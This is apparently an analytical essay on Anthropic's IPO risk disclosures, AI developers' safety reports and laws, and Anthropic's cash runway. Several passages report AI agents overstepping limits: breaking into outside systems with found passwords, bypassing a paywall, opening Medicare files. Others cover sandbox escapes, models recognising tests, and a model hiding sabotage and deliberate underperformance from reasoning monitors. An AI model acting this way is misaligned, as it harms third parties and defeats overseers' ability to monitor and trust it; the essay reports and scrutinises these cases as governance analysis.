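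Anthropic can't easily avoid this risk, because its business depends on the same process. In thezvi's reading, its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Its investors are therefore backing a plan to do more of what the company warns about. Anthropic also warned that its models' abilities could advance faster than its safety measures, but that those measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this is "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

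Anthropic warned that a single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. An uninsured loss would fall on Anthropic's shareholders until the company had nothing left, and then on the victims. Investors and the public would therefore both benefit from knowing how large a loss Anthropic could pay for.

Anthropic also told investors that the effects of regular AI use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", and that risks to children may be particularly acute. The New Republic argues that users deserve the same warning. Users can find it in the prospectus, but few people read securities filings.

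### What had already happened

The prospectus describes break-ins by Anthropic's own models. An outside partner running cybersecurity tests had left the test environment connected to the internet, despite instructions not to. Four models got into other organisations' real systems, in sessions lasting about 10 to 34 hours, as The Indian Express (2026) reports. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

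Anthropic blamed the badly configured test environment. It told investors that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. That is some reassurance about the models' goals, but a model can still do a lot of damage while trying to finish its assigned task. Correcting the configuration would keep future tests away from real systems, but it wouldn't show whether a model would do the same thing for a customer who had deliberately given it internet access.

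NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations, suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and reward. The day before the prospectus became public, Anthropic also said that Claude had bypassed a paywall without permission to get voter counts from the state of Georgia.

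The filing also includes a past case of people misusing the models, according to NDTV Profit. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and the group succeeded in a few cases. This gives investors some evidence that Anthropic's warning about cyberattacks describes a current problem, and that the company's monitoring can catch at least some attackers.

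Anthropic also reported in its risk factors that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, and a thief who had them could run a copy. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delay resembles the invented developer's six-week halt, except that Anthropic had not yet started training.

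Press accounts of the filing give no estimate of what the delay cost. Anthropic was much more exact about its third-quarter operating loss. Its amended prospectus of 2 November attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short contracts, which is more expensive than capacity on long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The delay may have cost little by comparison, because Anthropic could have used the chips for other work in the meantime. It manages them as a single pool and sends capacity wherever it is most productive. Investors would have found a low figure useful too, because it would suggest that the company can afford to delay again.

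Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves, but is unsure how much that will reduce its revenue and growth.

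This estimate is unusually useful because it puts a monetary figure on a conflict between safety and income. It is an imperfect measure of danger, since it leaves out customers Anthropic hasn't caught and includes breaches of commercial terms, some of which may harm nobody.

Anthropic disclosed less about its safety spending. In the draft that Hindustan Times describes, it called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff, but gave no figure. Earlier in October it had said publicly that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research during a sample week in July. That week may not be typical, and computing power is only part of the cost, but the figure shows that Anthropic could measure at least some of its safety effort.

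### Which statements contain numbers and expectations?

The table sorts six short quotations and two reported facts from Anthropic's filing, based on their wording in press reports. The last two rows are paraphrases.

| Statement | Has it happened? | Is there a number? | Does management say what it expects? | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | No, it is a possibility | No | No | Nolan |
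| AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Presented as a possibility | No | No | Ortutay |
| Models' awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" | The limit exists now, though Anthropic calls the awareness "potential" | No | No | Hindustan Times |
| The ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" | The cause has happened; the decline is a possibility | No | Only that it may get worse | Nolan |
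| Models "write a large and growing share of our code" | Yes | No | Only that the share is growing | Nolan |
| "No single insurer" may be able to cover a catastrophe | No, it is a possibility | No | No | CBS News |
| Four models broke into outside systems | Yes | Four models, 10 to 34 hours | No | The Indian Express |
| Customers who broke the rules provided part of the revenue | Yes | 5% to 7% | Yes, the share should fall | The Indian Express |

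The numbers in this sample all describe the past, and the only clear expectation concerns revenue. The lack of figures is understandable for the largest dangers, since nobody can reliably calculate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic could probably use its own records to quantify some of the other items, such as the share of its code that models write or how often its models appear to notice a test. An investor can't tell from the wording in the press accounts whether "large" means 30% or 90%.

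These eight statements are a small sample of a very long document. Journalists tend to pick the most alarming lines, which are often the least precise, so the sample may make the risk factors look vaguer than they are.

### What other developers have told investors

Some of SpaceX's warnings about AI concern specific features. It warns that Grok's "Spicy" mode for making images and "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations carry a higher risk of explicit content, misinformation and sexual images of people who haven't consented, and could attract regulators' attention. SpaceX designed these modes to be less restrained, so an investor can see that the company chose this risk and could remove it by switching the modes off. Anthropic's warning that models in general might act harmfully doesn't identify any such choice.

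Anthropic seems to have gone further than SpaceX in describing the largest dangers. Mills calls it the first company in modern history to take its risk factors to such "existential extremes", which would mean that SpaceX had not done so when it listed in June. Yet Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly endorsed Amodei's call in September for slower AI development. The two filings may therefore differ more because of how each company and its lawyers write than because of what their leaders believe.

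Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have discussed AI in their annual reports for several years. In their reports for 2024, each warned that AI could produce harmful, biased or inaccurate content, which could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or damage to the company's reputation. These are risks to an established business that has added AI to its products. The companies said little in these reports about whether their most capable models could escape their control, or how well they can test for that.

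Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, because its draft prospectus is still confidential. The company has said publicly that its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and that it paused some training afterwards, but outsiders don't know how the draft describes those events or whether OpenAI has told the SEC what the pause cost.

### Does Anthropic's prospectus play down the danger?

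Many journalists treated Anthropic's warnings as astonishingly frank, but thezvi thinks they were not frank enough. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

According to the Los Angeles Times, one version of the warning is that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which doesn't identify who might be irresponsible. But in the draft, Anthropic warned that its own development of highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". That sentence identifies the company and its products, although "harm" is much milder than extinction.

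The warnings quoted from the prospectus don't estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Anthropic's own people have done so in public. Amodei has put it at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The prospectus's phrase "could pose" is compatible with a chance of 20% or of one in a million, so someone who read only those warnings might well conclude that Anthropic's leaders are less worried than they are.

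These estimates aren't directly comparable with the prospectus. Amodei was talking about AI in general, including models that other companies might build, while a prospectus describes the risks of buying one company's shares. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence. Both men were giving personal judgements, and others in the industry strongly disagree. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called such fears a "distraction", and an investor who agrees with him might think that Anthropic's prospectus exaggerates the danger.

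The complaint is stronger on timing. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The prospectus has a corresponding warning about systems that take harmful actions at scale, but the passages that journalists quoted give no date. Amodei was describing what AI might be able to do, not predicting that it would happen. But his period ends between March and September 2027, within Anthropic's first year as a listed company. An attack like that would damage Anthropic's revenue even if another company's model carried it out, and Anthropic warned that an incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the whole industry. A reasonable investor would want to know that the chief executive thinks such an attack could become possible so soon.

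The prospectus and Amodei's statements differ less on slowing down than the complaint suggests. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators but not to slowing down alone. Thezvi objects to this policy, but he finds it in the prospectus too, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have weakened it for investors.

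On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety. The company was more guarded in its prospectus, where it warned that safety measures could make it fall behind competitors. It had good reason to be careful, because the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. If Anthropic had promised in the prospectus to delay any model that wasn't safe enough, and then released one that caused harm, investors could have cited the promise in court.

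That is part of a broader defence of the prospectus. The State of AI, written before the filing became public, notes that securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome and has no settled language for extinction. It suggests that a warning about extinction is "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". Thezvi himself notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to describe extinction carefully, because nobody would be left to sue. It gives the company much more reason to be careful about smaller accidents, which would leave many injured people and angry shareholders.

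The defence also rests on how rare such a warning is. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* still treated an end-of-civilisation risk factor as novel enough to justify a mock version. Anthropic's lawyers could have mentioned only regulation, lawsuits and reputational harm, and few investors would have been surprised, but the company included the possibility of human extinction in a document for which it and its directors can be sued. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless judges the prospectus "a fair example of the genre". The warning seems to be both rare and typical, since it describes an extraordinary danger in the same form that companies use to warn about losing key staff.

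So Anthropic didn't conceal the danger, but it left out the most informative parts of its leaders' views, which are how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon it could become possible. Investors could find those views in interviews and essays if they knew to look. They were less likely to get Anthropic to explain the difference between those statements and its filing before they bought shares. When the Los Angeles Times asked the company about its filing in October, it declined to comment, citing the SEC's restrictions on what companies may say while they are going public.

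## What do developers publish about safety outside their investor filings?

AI developers publish much more technical detail about safety in other documents than in their investor filings. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, more than half the length of its prospectus. Developers began publishing such documents voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now require some of their contents, whether the developer is private or listed.

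### Frameworks, system cards and Risk Reports

A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model gains them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

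Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar "critical capability levels", each with a lower alert threshold meant to give early warning. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Readers can see from this that the model is getting close to the critical level, which a simple pass or fail would not show.

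Anthropic has two safety frameworks. It describes the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. Version 3.4 of that policy, in effect since July 2026, includes rules on the timing, redaction and outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic wrote the second, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California law. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, but breaking a promise in a voluntary policy may damage only the company's reputation.

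A system card reports how one model performed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, child safety, mental health and political bias. It includes unflattering results, such as one from a test of the model as a programming and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. In that test, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is far more specific than the prospectus's warning that models might cause harm, and researchers can check whether the next model does better.

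Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one, even though it can still sabotage the company's code or research. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover unreleased models too. The August report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that the company did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's strongest public line. Thezvi was sceptical of these reports at first, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information "that it did not have to disclose".

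The reports are still late. The August report came out on 14 August but described the situation on 15 July. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so anyone who wanted Anthropic's assessment of that model had to read the separate system card.

### What developers admit they don't know

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before. Less than four weeks later, it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

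The phrase "cannot rule out" is useful because readers can learn from it how a developer handles an inconclusive test result. A developer that treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise will respond with stronger safeguards, while one that treats it as safe until tests show danger will release it with fewer. The SEC's 1989 guidance takes the more cautious approach to known uncertainties.

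Anthropic took a less cautious position on novel biological and chemical weapons in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and did not give a probability. It still kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

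Developers also admit, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, that models may notice when they are being tested. The system cards show how this affects particular results. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

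The drop to 3.1% may be a large improvement, but some of it may come from better recognition of tests rather than a weaker tendency to escape. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledged makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also relies on outside testing, monitoring during training, and research into the models' internal workings. These should help to separate the two explanations but can't do so completely.

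OpenAI has disclosed a related problem with monitoring its models. They write out some of their reasoning before they act, and the company uses other software to search that text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the software detecting it. It could also sometimes avoid detection while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested.

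These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. But if flagging relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, less readable reasoning could also lower the count. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

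### What makes a grade change

Anthropic summarizes its risk assessments in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". For Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, the rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 24 July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". Three weeks later, the Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

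Between those last two documents, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later explained that the new grade reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". So the grade changed mainly because the company had learned more about how its models could behave. Anthropic had not yet taken the break-ins fully into account when it gave the "very low" grade in July.

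The grade depends on a series of claims listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misbehaviour it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons for the last claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained these models, and its alignment test results. Anthropic rates the conclusions it draws from these reasons only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

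Several moderately strong reasons can support a much stronger conclusion if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Anthropic then runs a test that would catch such a model 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model often recognises the test and would be caught only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. That difference could justify a different grade even though the test result is the same. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

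Outside reviewers have sometimes found the reasoning too weak. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the grade for Opus 4.6 but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR was confident in the grade partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence depends on the developer's ability to detect incidents. In a separate review in May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" grade for the risk from AI that automates research.

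The August report contains another change of grade, with a more ordinary cause. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

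Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French account of the report, says that one internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the record of alerts. Anthropic later ran the exchanges through another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 of them. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

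Anthropic nevertheless changed its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". It reasoned that this gap, and a separate case in which contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, made other undiscovered gaps more likely. This seems right. Finding no damage is reassuring, but the people and systems meant to notice the failure missed it for eleven months.

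A grade can also stay the same while the evidence changes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had been checking whether AI was causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model with fairly similar abilities, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. But when the best estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, a reader would learn more from the number than from the word "low". Thezvi thinks such decisions come down to "vibes", though he agrees with Anthropic's overall grade for misalignment and its judgement on biological weapons.

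### How the scorecards rate them

Two independent scorecards from December 2025, before Anthropic's first Risk Report, compare what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, checks 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether a company discloses its training data, its computing power, its risk tests and how people use its models. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The image company Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

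The index is a limited guide to catastrophic risk, as IBM's score shows. IBM doesn't build models as capable as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and a company can earn many points for describing its data and energy use without saying anything about whether its models might escape control. Because the index measures disclosure across many subjects, a low score is better evidence that a company is secretive than that its models are dangerous.

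The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, deals more directly with harm. Its winter 2025 edition collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies. Eight experts then graded the companies in six areas using American school grades, where an A is worth about 4 points. Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) each received a C+, and Google DeepMind (2.08) received a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D-. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

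These grades combine what companies disclose with how well the panel thinks they behave, so a developer that honestly describes a serious weakness could lose points for the weakness. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its choice of indicators reflects what it considers important. Still, both scorecards rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google, with xAI well behind, which makes that ordering more credible than if it came from only one of them.

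### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

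| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million the year before | Broadly the same developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
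| What they publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Similar documents | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Incident reports and similar summaries, plus a statement filed with a new state office | The full framework and model reports; technical documents on request |
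| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a large company, the EU penalty can be far larger than California's. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would earn enough to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million in roughly 12 minutes, while an EU fine of 3% of those nine months' revenue would be about $1 billion. The EU rules also require the most detail, but most of it goes to officials, so a European regulator may know much more about a model than its developer's investors do.

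SB 53 also bans a developer of such models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post, an interview or a prospectus. A statement can violate the ban even if nobody bought shares because of it. The law also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published frameworks.

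The ban is narrow, mainly because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Investors' losses on their shares don't count towards the $1 billion. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A false statement about how often a chatbot gives children harmful advice would probably fall outside the ban.

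"Materially" is harder to interpret because SB 53 doesn't define it. Since the law exists to protect the public, a court might ask whether the statement would have mattered to a reasonable member of the public, or to the officials responsible for emergencies, rather than to a reasonable investor, as in securities law.

If a developer's model breaks into a hospital's computers on Monday, the company might still publish a system card on Friday describing the risk of losing control as "very low". The company can rely on an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances if its safety team hasn't yet learned of the break-in. That defence would be much weaker if the team had reported the break-in on Tuesday and managers left it out of the card. California's attorney general would still have to show that "very low" was false or misleading, which is difficult when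 the company has never said what probability it means. Publishing a figure, or even a definition, would give the state a more specific claim to test.

Silence by itself doesn't break the ban, just as it usually doesn't break Rule 10b-5. But a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, so omitting them can violate that separate duty. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and only from large developers. A smaller company that trains a sufficiently large model is bound by the ban but can't be fined under the law for breaking it.

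### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out and at least ten weeks after the agent opened the files.

That delay would exceed New York's 72-hour limit and might exceed California's 15 days, but neither deadline seems to have applied. New York's law was not yet in force. California requires reports only of critical safety incidents, which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent reading files it shouldn't have read doesn't obviously qualify.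 Even if it did, SB 53 would generally require the developer to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the foreign government whose files the agent opened.

Other developers have been slow to disclose incidents too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google revealed on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic identified its own three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs. OpenAI, by contrast, published its doubts about Astra's cyber abilities within a day of reaching them. A developer chooses when to test a new model and expects a result, but it may find a past break-in only by searching old records. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks those records can report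 an incident months after it happened and still be on time.

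## How much runway do AI developers have, and how do they report it?

Anthropic is the only stand-alone American developer of frontier models whose accounts are public. Those accounts contain most of what an outsider needs to estimate how long its money will last, but the estimate depends on how much customers spend and which contracts the company could leave. Outsiders know OpenAI's finances mainly from leaks, and xAI's finances are part of SpaceX's accounts. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong, gave investors an estimate, in months, of how long its money would last.

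### Anthropic's cash and its losses

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile. Together, these were about $9 billion less than the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Thezvi quotes $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments for 30 June, when the amount raised was also $141.1 billion. The total hardly changed during the third quarter, so Anthropic's net burn was close to zero.

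Yet Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter, after losing $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Most of this was the non-cash charge on its convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note becomes worth about $3 billion. The company records a loss of $2 billion because it now owes the investor more, although it has paid out no cash.

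Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) shows that as Anthropic's valuation rose, this charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. The operating loss for that half-year was only $693 million, less than 1% of the net loss. The revaluation costs other shareholders, because the noteholders receive a valuable part of the company, but it doesn't make the money run out sooner.

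The operating result is a better guide, although it includes some non-cash charges. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for the donation programme. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure that leaves out items such as pay in shares. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion for the quarter. This was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

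### Four estimates of Anthropic's runway

Anthropic's past burn is a poor predictor of its future burn because its computing contracts are about to become much larger. An estimate therefore has to start from the contracts. The cost of contracted computing is a commitment until Anthropic uses the capacity, and then it becomes an operating expense, so it is easy to count twice. Adding next year's commitments to this year's full operating expenses would double-count much of the computing bill.

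The accounts also split computing costs among the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. The $9.7 billion alone exceeds the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on all computing and infrastructure in that period, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

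The estimates below avoid double counting by removing computing from operating costs and putting the commitments in its place. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, so its adjusted costs were about $14.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that:

other costs = 14.5 − 9.9 = about $4.6 billion a quarter, or $18.2 billion a year

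The amended prospectus of 2 November put commitments at $69.8 billion for the twelve months to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves $377.7 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or about $116 billion a year. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that an amendment on 10 November raised the first-year figure to $70.7 billion and the overall total from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. These changes would affect the results only slightly.

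The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and starts from 30 September 2026. The last three rows add $117.6 billion from the listing and the private share sale, before fees. The last two also include revenue and other costs, both held constant after the first day.

| Estimate | Money available | Net burn in the first year | Runway if that burn continues | Runway if commitments rise as contracted |
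| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash against commitments alone | $131.8 billion | $69.8 billion | 23 months | 18 months |
| The same, with listing proceeds | $249.4 billion | $69.8 billion | 43 months | 31 months |
| Revenue at the third-quarter pace | $249.4 billion | $20.2 billion | 148 months | Beyond the end of 2030 |
| Revenue a third lower | $249.4 billion | $42.8 billion | 70 months | 40 months |

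The first two rows assume that Anthropic receives no money from customers, so they are much too pessimistic as predictions. But they show that Anthropic could pay its first-year commitments from the cash it had before the listing.

In the third row, revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year. Anthropic burns $20.2 billion in the first year and about $67 billion a year after that. It has about $13 billion left at the end of 2030. The simple division gives more than twelve years because it leaves out the rise in commitments. If revenue is a third lower, the money runs out around the end of January 2030.

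Assuming that revenue stays flat for four years is also pessimistic, since it grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. To pay for its contracted computing and other costs without using savings, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $134 billion from late 2027, roughly twice its third-quarter pace. Two more quarters of 47% growth would take it past that level. Understanding AI (2026) argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending. The $134 billion figure is lower partly because it includes only contracts that Anthropic has already signed and keeps other costs constant, which is unlikely in a company growing so fast.

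The estimates are probably too generous in another respect. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter and expects to use more of it in the near future. If it spent another $5 billion a quarter on top of its existing commitments, first-year burn in the third row would double to about $40 billion. The estimates also exclude taxes, delays in customers' payments and interest income, which was more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026.

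### Which contracts could Anthropic leave?

Some commitments are more binding than others. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* described a draft prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. For example, Anthropic can leave its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

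The SpaceX contracts are much more flexible. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), Anthropic can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice starting in 2027. The full bill is $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. If the commitments in the table include all of it, Anthropic could drop a large expense in an emergency. The table leaves out much of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX if it counts only payments the company can't avoid. Cancelling would take away capacity that Anthropic uses to earn revenue, so it would save less than the full bill.

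Anthropic's customers can get out of their commitments more easily than Anthropic can get out of its own. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of revenue in that period, and losing all five would take Anthropic most of the way to the table's last row. Revenue could also fall without any customers leaving if competition forced Anthropic to lower prices.

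Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering discounts to businesses that promise to spend a minimum amount over several years. Kahn reports that in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is less than one-sixth of its computing commitments for the next year, so most of the revenue it needs will have to come from customers who haven't promised to spend anything.

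### Leases and lenders

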